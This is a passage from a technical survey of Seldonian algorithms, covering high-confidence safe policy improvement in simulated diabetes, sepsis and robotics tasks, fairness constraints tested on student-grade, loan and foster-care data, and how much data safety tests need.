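The one-shot version has the same two steps as the standard Seldonian design, candidate selection and a safety test. Candidate selection scores a policy by its estimated return if the policy is expected to pass the test, and otherwise by the predicted lower bound on its return. When data are scarce, the algorithm also mixes the candidate with the current policy to keep the two close. In an equal mix, an action that the current policy takes 40% of the time is taken between 20% and 70% of the time.

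Thomas and colleagues tried the truncated bound, Student's t and a bootstrap that corrects for skew. They called the algorithm "safe" with the truncated bound and "semi-safe" with the other two, terms that later became "Seldonian" and "quasi-Seldonian". On artificial data with a long tail of high values, the truncated bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap's error rate was close to the permitted 5%, and Student's t had a lower rate in small samples. Student's t was too lenient in the earlier example because the rare values were disasters, but here they are high returns. A sample that misses them usually makes the lower bound too low, which errs on the side of safety.

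In the mountain-car problem, with δ at 5%, the truncated bound never allowed a policy change with 50 trajectories. It allowed one with 900, and mixing reduced the number needed to 400. With 5,000 trajectories, the algorithm reached an optimal policy whichever bound it used.

The repeated version, Daedalus, keeps a list of approved policies. In each round it runs the policy on the list that looks best, adds the new trajectories to its data, and searches for a better policy. If a candidate passes the test, Daedalus adds it to the list and discards the test data, because those data have influenced which policy runs next and therefore which candidates the algorithm will find later. As with any repeated run, the error probabilities add up over the rounds.

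Discarding test data is wasteful, so a variant called Daedalus2 reuses it. Even with the truncated bound, Daedalus2's guarantee is exact only until the policy first changes. Thomas and colleagues used this variant in their experiments because they expected the bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the error from reusing data.

They tested it on mountain car, a 4 × 4 grid that an agent must cross in as few steps as possible, and a marketing simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data. The bootstrap needed the least data, with improvements after as few as 50 trajectories, and the truncated bound needed the most. The algorithm never approved a policy below the floor in the grid or marketing tests, and it approved one less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car. But the marketing results come from only ten runs, too few to confirm an error rate below 5%.

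Improving the policy repeatedly also made better use of the data. After 200 mountain-car trajectories, Daedalus2 had an average return of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the one-shot version with an approximate bound. Each improved policy produces trajectories closer to those of even better policies, which tightens the bounds on those policies.

### Separating harm from reward

A floor on the return is not enough when a policy can raise the average return while causing more of some particular harm. In their 2019 framework, Thomas and colleagues therefore let the user supply a second score, r′(H), which is lower the more harm a trajectory H contains. The constraint function is

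g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

where θ₀ is the current policy. Labeling outcomes as harmful or not, as described earlier, is the special case in which r′(H) is −1 for a trajectory with harm and 0 for one without. The user still only has to recognize harm in a record, but a graded score can also reflect how severe it is.

A user could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Thomas and colleagues object that it is often unclear how large the penalty should be. An algorithm with limited data may also return a policy that scores worse than the current one, so even a large penalty may not prevent harm. Their diabetes experiment tests this.

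### The diabetes experiment

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and inject it before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. The policy in the experiment is a simple dose calculator:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The target blood sugar is 108 mg/dL. CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the drop in blood sugar expected from one unit. Both differ from person to person. If a patient at 158 mg/dL is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5 give a dose of 10 units, with 4 to lower blood sugar to the target and 6 to cover the meal. A CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10 give about 12 units. For the simulated patient, the first pair of settings was nearly optimal, while the second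 often caused hypoglycemia.

Thomas and colleagues used T1DMS, a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of diabetes treatments. The patient, adult#003, ate three meals of random size at random times each day, and each day was one trajectory. They assumed that a doctor had proposed ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and that the calculator drew a new pair from these ranges every day. Without this variation, the records would contain no information about other settings.

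The algorithm could narrow the doctor's ranges to any of 27 smaller rectangles, each covering a quarter of the original area. Because the calculator draws its settings only once a day, this approach avoids the long products of ratios that make importance sampling so noisy. With uniform draws, the basic estimate for a rectangle is the average score on the days whose settings fell inside it, roughly a quarter of all days. The researchers reduced the noise further with predictions from a simulated patient similar to adult#003. The best settings for that patient would have given adult#003 frequent hypoglycemia, so the predictions could not have replaced the real records.

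The reward penalized the squared distance between blood glucose and a target of 108 mg/dL at every minute, with twice the weight for values below the target. The harm score counted only values below the target, so it included mild dips as well as hypoglycemia, which the researchers defined as 70 mg/dL or less, but it penalized deep dips much more.

With only 27 candidates, the algorithm did not need to split the data. It computed an upper bound on r′ for the current settings and a lower bound for each rectangle, dividing the 5% failure probability equally among these 28 bounds. A rectangle passed if its lower bound was at least as high as the upper bound for the current settings. The algorithm returned the passing rectangle with the highest estimated reward. The bounds used Student's t, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

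The comparison algorithm was the same but had no constraint. It returned the rectangle with the highest estimated reward, relying on the reward's penalty for low blood sugar.

In 200 trials, the comparison algorithm often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did with any amount of data. Zero violations in 200 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the true violation rate. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm first found improvements with about a month of data, and by about 180 days (which the researchers call five months) it found one in every trial.

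The constraint caused little delay. With about 75 days of data, the comparison algorithm had become safe in at least 95% of trials, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning solutions frequently at around the same point. But a user of the comparison algorithm would not have known that 75 days was enough. The doctor's ranges don't explain the result, since they included dangerous settings and applied to both algorithms.

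The researchers also tried other definitions of harm, with 32 trials each. Limiting the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL took more data, probably because most minutes then have a score of zero. When they instead required that time at or above 180 mg/dL not increase, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. Each of the 27 rectangles would have either violated that constraint or lowered the reward. In the original experiment, time above 180 mg/dL had often increased, which the user had not prohibited. Tests on all ten adults in the simulator gave similar results, with violation rates well below 5%.

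All of this took place in a simulator, and the calculator did not account for insulin still active from earlier injections. Thomas and colleagues say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

A later version of the experiment suggests that the data requirement depends heavily on the setup. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* uses a different patient and an open-source approximation of an older simulator. At first, the algorithm could choose the size of the new rectangle, and it chose one so small that it contained only a few days of data. The developers then fixed the area at a third of the original. In 100 trials, the algorithm began returning solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return one every time. It never violated the constraint, while a version without the constraint still violated it with 100 days of data. The developers had estimated the current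 level of harm from 5,000 simulated days, which a real doctor would not have.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Importance sampling estimates the effect of a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method called SPIBB that instead treats each decision separately and changes the old policy only where the records contain enough examples.

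SPIBB fits a model of the environment to recorded data and counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must take it there with the same probability as the old one. SPIBB sets the remaining probabilities to maximize the expected return in the model. Suppose that in one state the old policy chooses doses A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and that only C and D appear fewer than N times. The new policy keeps 20% for C and 10% for D, and gives the remaining 70% to whichever of A and B looks better in the model.

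This prevents a common error, in which an ordinary algorithm may build a policy around an action that appears only once or twice in the data and happened to turn out well.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)) − (estimated improvement)

Here V is the largest possible return, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the old policy is known, and that it produced the data. Laroche and colleagues describe the guarantee as Bayesian, meaning that the probability is over possible environments given the data, whereas in a Seldonian constraint it is over possible data sets.

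The guarantee provides little assurance at the values of N used in the experiments. One experiment used a grid with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For N = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term of ζ is about 128, but returns could not exceed 1, so the theorem rules out nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take an N of about 33 million. Support for using SPIBB at practical sample sizes therefore comes from experiments.

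Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times and measured the average return in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning improved the policy on average but sometimes produced a disastrous one. A SPIBB variant that can make rare actions less likely, but not more likely, outperformed the old policy even in the worst runs. This variant has no safety proof, but it was safer in most tests than the version that has one. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but improved the policy less. On random problems with 50 states, only the SPIBB methods were safe when the old policy was already very good. When the old policy was poor, ordinary learning did better because SPIBB was too cautious with small data sets.

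A neural-network version of SPIBB replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the records contained. In a simulated helicopter task, it improved on the old policy, while the same network without SPIBB produced a policy much worse than the old one. The theorem does not cover this version because the helicopter's position and speed vary continuously.

Importance sampling can require exponentially more data as sequences get longer. SPIBB avoids this problem, but if the states omit something relevant, its fitted model can be wrong even for state-action pairs that appear often in the data.

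### Protecting several outcomes at once

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends SPIBB's protection from a single return to several, such as survival and avoidance of unusual treatments. The user gives each return a weight, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted sum while trying to keep every return at least as high as under the old policy. This protection remains even if the weights are badly chosen.

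The method builds on *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the strict count threshold with a budget, ε. The new policy may slightly change the probability of a rarely seen action, and larger changes use more of the budget. Satija and colleagues also require the new action probabilities in every state to be at least as good as the old ones for each outcome, according to the fitted model.

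Their theorem limits the loss on each outcome to εV/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments are again more informative than the bound, because γ was 0.99 in the grid tests, so even the smallest ε they list for those tests, 0.01, allows a loss as large as V.

The researchers generated 100 random 10 × 10 grids in which an agent had to reach a goal quickly and avoid pits. A failure meant doing worse than the old policy on either outcome. An algorithm that maximized only the weighted sum failed often, however much data it had. With small values of ε, the new method stayed below the permitted failure rate of 10% with as few as 10 trajectories. An alternative based on importance sampling also stayed below 10%, but it improved the policy less than the new method did when the researchers tuned ε for each setting. This alternative used Student's t, so it is only quasi-Seldonian.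 Its formula also uses the safety data during the search, which undermines the limit of δ on the probability of failure.

Satija and colleagues then used hospital records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, into 25 actions. The survival score added 100 points if a patient lived and subtracted 100 if the patient died. A separate score subtracted 10 points for each treatment decision that appeared fewer than 10 times in the training data. The table shows estimates for new policies when the user weighted only the survival score.

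| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |

The score of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of patients survived, compared with roughly 82% under the doctors. That is hard to believe, and an algorithm that prefers rarely tried treatments is likely to produce such overestimates. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors. Ordinary learning recommended them in 562 of those states, and a multi-objective policy with equal weights recommended them in 93. With equal weights, adding the constraints barely changed the scores, because the policy learned from the weighted sum alone already satisfied them.

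All these figures are estimates from old records, since nobody treated patients with the new policies. Satija and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as evidence that the policies are ready for intensive care.

### When a simulator supplies fresh data

A robotics team with a simulator can generate new scenarios whenever a candidate policy fails its test, which a hospital cannot do with patients. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses this ability to feed the failures back into the search for a policy.

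Curcio and colleagues' algorithm first optimizes a neural-network policy on a small set of scenarios, then tests it on new random ones. If the policy breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated minimum reward, the algorithm adds the failed scenarios to the training set and searches again. It stops when a policy passes in every test scenario. Passing this test certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy fails in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues set both δ and ε to 1%.

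For a single test, 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough, because a policy that fails more than 1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all. But the loop may test many policies, and each test is another chance for such a policy to pass by luck. Curcio and colleagues report that their policies passed well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios. By the union bound, requiring 1,000 would keep the total chance of accepting a policy that fails too often below 1% for about 230 attempts.

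They tested the method on simulated robots that walk, run or swim. For a humanoid robot, it certified a minimum reward of 12,240, higher than the *average* reward of any other method they list. They write that this robot never falls, whatever its starting position, but the certificate allows failure in up to 1% of scenarios. They also ran the safety part of the test on 25 published policies trained by standard methods, and only 6 passed. On six tasks with a speed limit, all their policies passed, usually with rewards close to those of other methods that sometimes broke the limit.

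The method takes a lot of computing time. The humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours on one, while the standard methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card. The certificate applies only to scenarios like those the simulator generates. Curcio and colleagues added random errors of about 1% to the robots' sensors and motors and could still certify policies for every task, but they have not yet tested the policies on physical robots.

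## What do high-confidence fairness guarantees deliver?

A fairness constraint limits how differently a model treats two groups of people, whereas the constraints in the previous section limited how much harm a policy causes. Much of the evidence on fairness constraints comes from records of real people rather than simulators, though some experiments add invented outcomes to those records.

### Fairness definitions as constraint functions

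Thomas and colleagues list more than a dozen definitions of fairness from the literature and use six of them in experiments on students' grades. In the table, PR is the positive rate, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, each for group A or group B.

| Definition | Constraint function g | τ in the grade experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean prediction error | abs(error(A) − error(B)) − τ | 0.05 |
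| Demographic parity | abs(PR(A) − PR(B)) − τ | 0.15 |
| Disparate impact | τ − min(PR(A)/PR(B), PR(B)/PR(A)) | 0.80 |
| Equal opportunity | abs(FNR(A) − FNR(B)) − τ | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | abs(FPR(A) − FPR(B)) − τ | 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | abs(FPR(A) − FPR(B)) + abs(FNR(A) − FNR(B)) − τ | 0.35 |

Most of these definitions originally required exact equality, which no one can certify from a finite data set, so the constraints allow a tolerance. Some tolerances are generous. For example, a classifier that predicts success for 60% of men and 46% of women meets the limit for demographic parity.

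The value of 0.80 for disparate impact comes from the 80% rule, which a California advisory committee developed in 1971 and the US Supreme Court later applied to hiring. Under this rule, an employer who hires half of the male applicants must hire at least 40% of the female applicants. Thomas and colleagues warn that the machine learning version does not always match the legal concept.

A ratio constraint also depends on which prediction counts as positive. In a Seldonian Toolkit loan tutorial, the positive prediction is that someone is a *high* credit risk. Suppose a model flags 5% of men and 10% of women. The ratio of the flagged shares is 0.5, which badly fails the 80% rule, but the ratio of the shares not flagged is 0.95, which passes easily. A constraint on the difference between the rates has the same result either way.

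### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues used 43,303 Brazilian students' scores on nine entrance exams to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4. The constraint limited the gap in mean prediction error between men and women to 0.05 grade points, with δ set to 5%.

Least squares produced a gap of 0.28. A small neural network and a random forest each produced a gap of 0.27, so a more flexible model did not help. All three overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm, which used Student's t, kept the gap to 0.03. Two variants that also penalized the gap during the search had gaps of 0.03 and 0.01.

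None of these models used gender as an input. For a linear model, the gap depends only on the weights of the nine exams and on each group's average scores and grades. The algorithm can therefore close the gap only by shifting weight toward exams on which women did relatively well. This moves the weights away from those that predict grades most accurately, and the mean squared error rose slightly. Thomas and colleagues caution that people often misread their chart as showing better predictions for every student.

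This experiment shows that the constraint can be met with little loss of performance, but it hardly tests the 5% failure probability. The researchers trained each model 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and the algorithm always returned a model. But any two of those training sets share all but one of their students, so the runs amount to a test on one data set rather than on thousands of independent ones.

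### Five definitions on the same data

A second experiment did repeat the random draw of students. Thomas and colleagues turned the task into classification by predicting whether a student's average grade would reach 3.0, and enforced the other five definitions in the table one at a time. For each amount of training data, they ran 250 trials, each with a new random sample of students, and tested the resulting classifier on a larger sample of the remaining students.

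They compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian classifier with standard methods that ignore fairness and with two fairness-aware methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. All the models were linear.

- *Violations.* Both Seldonian versions stayed below 5% for every definition and every amount of data. The standard methods usually broke the limits, however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints met the limits in some settings, but each broke them in others.
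- *Returned models.* The other methods always returned a classifier. With small samples, the Seldonian versions often returned NSF.
- *Accuracy.* The Seldonian versions were less accurate in some cases with little data. With enough data, they consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair.

The comparison partly favors the Seldonian algorithms by design. Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact, through a substitute that is easier to optimize. The version of Fairlearn in the test came with code for demographic parity and equalized odds, so the researchers had it enforce equalized odds in place of the other three definitions. Failures on definitions a method does not target are unsurprising, but on small training sets both methods also often returned unfair classifiers for definitions they were built to enforce, which is more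 telling. A likely reason is that a classifier trained to just meet the limit on its training data will often exceed it in the population. In the Seldonian algorithms, candidate selection leaves a margin below the limit, and the safety test catches many of the remaining failures.

(Thomas and colleagues also say that all the classifiers avoid *disparate treatment*, since none takes gender as an input. But their own definition requires a model to be learned without access to gender, and a Seldonian algorithm needs gender during training to estimate g.)

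The toolkit's loan tutorial describes a smaller experiment of the same kind, with 1,000 applicants in a German credit data set and 50 trials at each of 15 sample sizes. It counts violations only among the models that the algorithm returns, which is a stricter measure than δ. But 50 trials are too few to confirm a rate of 5%, because even with no violations in 50 returned models, the 95% upper bound is 5.8%.

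### Learning from decisions with partial feedback

The grade data contain the outcome for every student, whatever a model would have predicted, but a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. The bank's problem is an example of a *contextual bandit*, in which the decision-maker sees some information about a person, takes one action, and observes the reward of that action but not of the alternatives.

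RobinHood, whose interval arithmetic rules appeared earlier, is a Seldonian algorithm for this setting (Metevier et al., *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, 2019). It combines typed formulas, importance weights and a safety test on separate data. There is only one decision per person, so each weight is a single ratio.

RobinHood has the usual guarantee for each constraint. Its developers also proved a *consistency* theorem, which rules out the trivial algorithm that always returns NSF. For n records,

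Pr(a(D) ≠ NSF and g(a(D)) ≤ 0) → 1 as n → ∞

The proof has two steps. As the amount of candidate data grows, the predicted upper bound for every policy converges to the true g, so candidate selection eventually stops choosing policies that are unacceptable or too close to the limit. The bound in the safety test also converges, so a candidate whose true g is below the limit by some margin eventually passes.

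The theorem assumes that at least one policy satisfies the constraint by a margin. If the only acceptable policies had g exactly equal to 0, their upper bounds might stay above 0 at every sample size. The theorem also assumes that g changes continuously with the quantities in its formula, which can fail if the formula divides by something that may be zero. It further assumes that the reward estimates and confidence bounds converge to the true values, and that a technical smoothness condition holds. The proof also assumes that candidate selection finds the best-scoring policy, which no practical search can guarantee for a large neural network. The theorem does not specify how many records are needed for its conclusion to hold.

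Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, loan approvals and predictions of whether offenders would commit new crimes. They trained on 40% of the loan and crime data, keeping the rest for evaluation, and on 80% of the tutoring data. In every case, 60% of the training data went to the safety test, which amounts to only 24% of all the loan and crime records. This helps explain why the algorithm mostly used Student's t and, for tutoring, the bootstrap, alongside Hoeffding's inequality. RobinHood returned fair policies with rewards competitive with those of other bandit algorithms. A conference reviewer noticed that the other algorithms' violation rates approached RobinHood's as the data grew, so its advantage was mainly at smaller sample sizes.

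The reviewers of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* disagreed about how much the consistency theorem assumes. One called the existence of a fair policy a very strong assumption. Another pointed out that a random policy would be fair, and asked why the algorithm doesn't return that instead of NSF. The second reviewer is right about constraints on rates, because a bank that decides every application by coin toss has equal approval and error rates in all groups. But approving loans at random could be much worse than the bank's current practice, so it makes a poor default. For other constraints, such as a minimum benefit for each group, a random policy may not satisfy the constraint.

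*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), a later paper by other researchers, argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large data sets with many variables. It attributes this to the high-probability guarantee and the *black-box* search, which tries out policies without using derivatives. It also says the method might sacrifice a lot of performance for fairness. Thomas and colleagues had already named the search as the main computational bottleneck of their own regression algorithms. The search is the easier problem to fix, because the guarantee doesn't depend on it, and the toolkit can now use gradient descent instead. Independent tests would help to settle how much the guarantee itself still limits the method, since the framework's developers ran all the experiments described so far in this section.

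### Effects that appear years later

A classifier can satisfy any definition in the table and still leave a group worse off. For example, equal approval rates may lead a bank to lend to people who then default and damage their credit. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present an algorithm called ELF that constrains such *delayed impact* directly. The constraint function is

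g(θ) = τ − E[I | group]

where I is some later measure of well-being, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the decision. Higher values are better, so the constraint requires an average of at least τ in the group. ELF does not need a formula that links predictions to later well-being. It needs records of an old classifier's predictions and of what happened to people afterward, which it reweights in the same way as RobinHood.

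The proof makes several assumptions about those records:

- The support condition for importance sampling holds, so the old classifier must have made its predictions partly at random, with known probabilities.
- A given prediction has the same effect on a given kind of person, whichever classifier made it. This could fail if a new policy approved so many loans that it changed local house prices.
- The population has not changed. Weber and colleagues concede that this is a demanding assumption here, because observing an effect after ten years means relying on ten-year-old decisions (a later section deals with changing populations).

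In their experiment, τ is the average impact recorded under the old classifier. They treat this estimate as a known number, so the guarantee is relative to the estimate. The diabetes algorithm, by contrast, also computed a bound for the current policy.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care, predicting from five attributes whether each would have a full-time job after leaving the program. They required an accuracy of at least 75% and an average impact at least as high as under the old classifier for both White and Black youth, with δ at 10% for each group. ELF never violated an impact constraint in 500 trials at any sample size. Every classifier from the other methods, including Fairlearn and Seldonian algorithms with ordinary fairness constraints, violated at least one. ELF returned no classifier when it had fewer than 1,000 records, but it returned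 one in 91% of trials with 4,096. With 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank as the data grew.

This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers invented the delayed impact. In the main experiment it was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus a small random amount that did not depend on the classifier. To keep the average impact from falling, a classifier therefore only had to predict a job for each group at least as often as the old classifier had. The other methods were not designed to do that. ELF was not given the formula, so the experiment shows that it can learn an effect from records, but not how well it would handle real effects on people's lives, which are probably much weaker relative to random variation. When Weber and colleagues weakened the link between prediction and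 impact, ELF still never returned an unfair model, but it returned NSF more often and its accuracy fell to as low as 84%.

### Representations that limit every later classifier

An organization may want to share data without knowing what the recipients will use it to predict. It can convert each person's record into a *representation*, a list of numbers that summarizes the record, and release only that. Luo, Hoag and Thomas extended the Seldonian approach to this case in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023). *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) continues this work, measuring unfairness as the largest demographic-parity gap that any later classifier could produce from the representation. Its algorithm returns NSF if it cannot limit this gap with enough confidence.

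Limiting the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, for every classifier that could use a representation, is equivalent to limiting how well anyone can guess a person's group from that representation. If the two groups are equally common and the largest possible gap is d, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2. A limit of 0.1 on the gap therefore means that nobody can guess the group correctly more than 55% of the time.

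The 2025 method uses an adversary, a model trained to make this guess. Poor guesses from the adversary don't prove that the group is well hidden, because a better adversary might succeed. A certificate based on an adversary therefore requires either an adversary close to the best possible or a further argument that covers better ones.

The guarantee also covers only classifiers whose sole input is the representation. If a lender adds an applicant's postcode as an input, the limit no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover gaps in error rates. Hiding the group can limit accuracy too. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay their loans, a perfect predictor has a demographic-parity gap of 0.2, so a limit of 0.1 rules it out.

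### Certifying fairness without enough evidence

Other recent work certifies the fairness of already-trained models. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests a model on held-out data without assuming the shape of their distribution. But its certification procedure takes zero disparity as its null hypothesis and certifies the model as fair unless the data contradict this.

Some auditing procedures certify a model as fair unless a test finds significant evidence that it is unfair, which reverses the burden of proof in a Seldonian safety test. Suppose an auditor has data on only 20 men and 20 women, and the model gives a positive prediction to 10 of the men and 6 of the women. An ordinary test of equal rates gives a p-value of about 0.2, so at a 5% level the procedure would certify the model as fair despite an observed gap of 20 percentage points. With 2,000 men and 2,000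 women and the same rates, it would find the model unfair. A Seldonian test that limits the gap to 10 percentage points would reject the model in both cases. Having less data makes a Seldonian test harder to pass and the ordinary test easier, so readers need to know which kind of test a "certified fair" model passed.

### When two definitions cannot both hold

Suppose half of the applicants in group A and a fifth of those in group B would repay a loan. A classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. But it approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.64, so it fails the 80% rule. Among approved applicants, 80% in group A repay and 50% in group B, so it also fails *conditional use accuracy equality*, which requires a prediction to be equally reliable in both groups.

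Better training cannot remove the conflict. When the error rates are equal across groups,

PR(A) − PR(B) = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × (difference in repayment rates)

The repayment rates here differ by 0.3, so a user who also wants approval rates within 0.05 of each other must accept a classifier whose true-positive and false-positive rates differ by less than 0.17. That difference was 0.6 for the original classifier and is 0 for a coin toss.

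A Seldonian algorithm given both constraints may therefore return a classifier that is little better than guessing. If the user also requires a minimum accuracy, as Weber and colleagues did, the algorithm will usually return NSF instead. The user can't tell from a single NSF result whether the constraints conflict or there is too little data, although only a conflict will keep producing NSF as the data grow. These limits remain even when users write their own definitions, as one of RobinHood's reviewers stressed, and somebody still has to decide which definition matters more.

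### Groups, subgroups and individuals

All the guarantees in this section concern averages over groups, and an average can hide large differences within a group. Suppose a bank approves every urban man and every rural woman and rejects everyone else. If the four subgroups are equally large, the bank approves half of the applicants of each gender and half of those in each location. It therefore satisfies demographic parity for gender and for location, even though it rejects every urban woman and every rural man.

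A user can add constraints for combinations of attributes, but the subgroups soon become small. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) sorted the people in Adult, a standard benchmark data set, into cells whose members share the same value for every recorded variable. Cells of 25 or fewer people contained 37% of the non-white people and 9% of the white people. A safety test for such a small cell would nearly always fail, which makes separate constraints hardest to use for the people whom broad averages protect least.

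O'Neill and Costello propose a classifier that can decline to predict for particular people instead of rejecting a whole model. For instance, if 50 of 100 people with identical records repaid their loans, approving all of them and rejecting all of them are equally indefensible, so the classifier abstains. On three data sets it was more accurate than ordinary classifiers, but only on the subgroups for which it made predictions, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. It also accepts a prediction unless the data contradict it, which is a weaker standard than requiring evidence that a harm is below a limit.

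Even if a guarantee covered every subgroup, a rejected applicant could not tell from it whether the decision was correct. A bank could choose carefully among men and at random among women and still approve both at the same rate. Some fairness definitions concern individuals. For example, causal fairness, as Thomas and colleagues define it, requires the same prediction for two people who differ only in the protected attribute. But any model that ignores gender satisfies this definition, including the least-squares model whose errors for men and women differed by 0.28 grade points.

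## How much data is needed, and how often is nothing returned?

A safety test can reject an acceptable model because it has too few records. The number of records it needs depends mainly on how far the model's true rate of harm is below the user's limit. This distance, Δ, is 0.05 if the limit is 10% and the model harms 5% of people.

### Deriving the sample size

With Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate passes if its observed harm rate plus the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is no higher than the limit, where n is the number of safety records. The observed rate falls below the true rate about half the time. When the margin equals Δ, the candidate therefore passes about half the time. Solving for n gives

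n = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

With a failure probability δ of 5%, about 600 records are needed when the distance Δ is 0.05, and about 15,000 when Δ is 0.01. The failure probability matters much less than the distance. Cutting δ to 0.5% raises the 600 to only about 1,060.

Most users would want a good model to pass more often than half the time. Let β be the probability that a good candidate fails by chance. Applying Hoeffding's inequality a second time gives a number of records that is always enough:

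n = (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β))² / (2Δ²)

If β is also 5%, the good candidate passes 95% of the time and n is four times as large, or 2,400 for Δ = 0.05. This is a worst-case figure. For a model with a true harm rate of 5%, about 1,000 records would be enough, because the observed rate varies less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

Only records to which the constraint applies count toward n. If the constraint protects a group that makes up 5% of the data, the user needs 20n records for the safety test, plus the candidate data. The last column of the table assumes a group of this size and that 60% of the data is used for the safety test.

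| Δ | Safety records to pass half the time | Safety records to pass 95% of the time | Total records for a 5% group to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 600 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 2,400 | 80,000 |
| 0.02 | 3,700 | 15,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 2,000,000 |

Tighter bounds reduce these numbers. With the exact binomial bound, a model with a 5% harm rate and a 10% limit needs about 110 records to pass half the time, instead of 600.

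Candidate selection can also make up for scarce data by choosing a more cautious model, which increases Δ. In the UMass tutorial, two constraints require a mean squared error between 1.25 and 2.0, so an acceptable line's error can be at most 0.375 from the nearer limit. The algorithm returned nothing with the smallest data sets. As the data grew, it first returned lines with errors near the middle of the range, then more accurate lines with errors closer to 1.25.

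### Rare harms, several constraints and weighted records

If the limit is 0.1%, Δ cannot exceed 0.001, because a harm rate cannot be negative. Passing a model that never causes harm then takes 1.5 million records with Hoeffding's inequality, but only about ln(1/δ)/τ, or 3,000, with the exact binomial bound. For rare harms, the choice of bound can therefore change the amount of data needed by a factor of about 500. With the exact bound, a model that causes harm in 0.05% of cases, half the limit, needs about 9,200 records to pass half the time.

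Every additional constraint is another chance for a good model to fail. If a model passes each of five independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all five only 77% of the time. To bring this back to 95%, the user can set β to 1% for each test, which requires a modest increase in data, from 2,400 records to 3,000. In practice, the amount of data needed usually depends on the hardest constraint, such as one for a small group.

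Importance weights can greatly increase the amount of data needed. In the earlier example of a clinic that considered reversing the shares of two drugs, the weighted outcome of one patient has a variance of 1.94, compared with 0.21 if the clinic ran the new policy. An equally precise estimate from the old records therefore takes about nine times as many patients. Weber and colleagues point out that a candidate that differs greatly from the old model has large weights, which widen its confidence interval and make it fail the test. An NSF may therefore mean only that the candidate was too different from the old model to evaluate.

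Raising the share of data held back for the safety test from 60% to 80% offsets a drop in Δ of about 13%, so the change helps only if the smaller candidate sample reduces Δ by less than that. UMass suggests treating the split as an optimal stopping problem, in which candidate selection keeps taking records from the safety data until taking more would do more harm than good.

### Measured return rates

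In the hiring problem from the first section, Thomas and colleagues limited the gap in prediction errors to 0.1, with δ at 5%, and ran 200 trials for each amount of data. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials, while the version with Student's t needed about 10,000.

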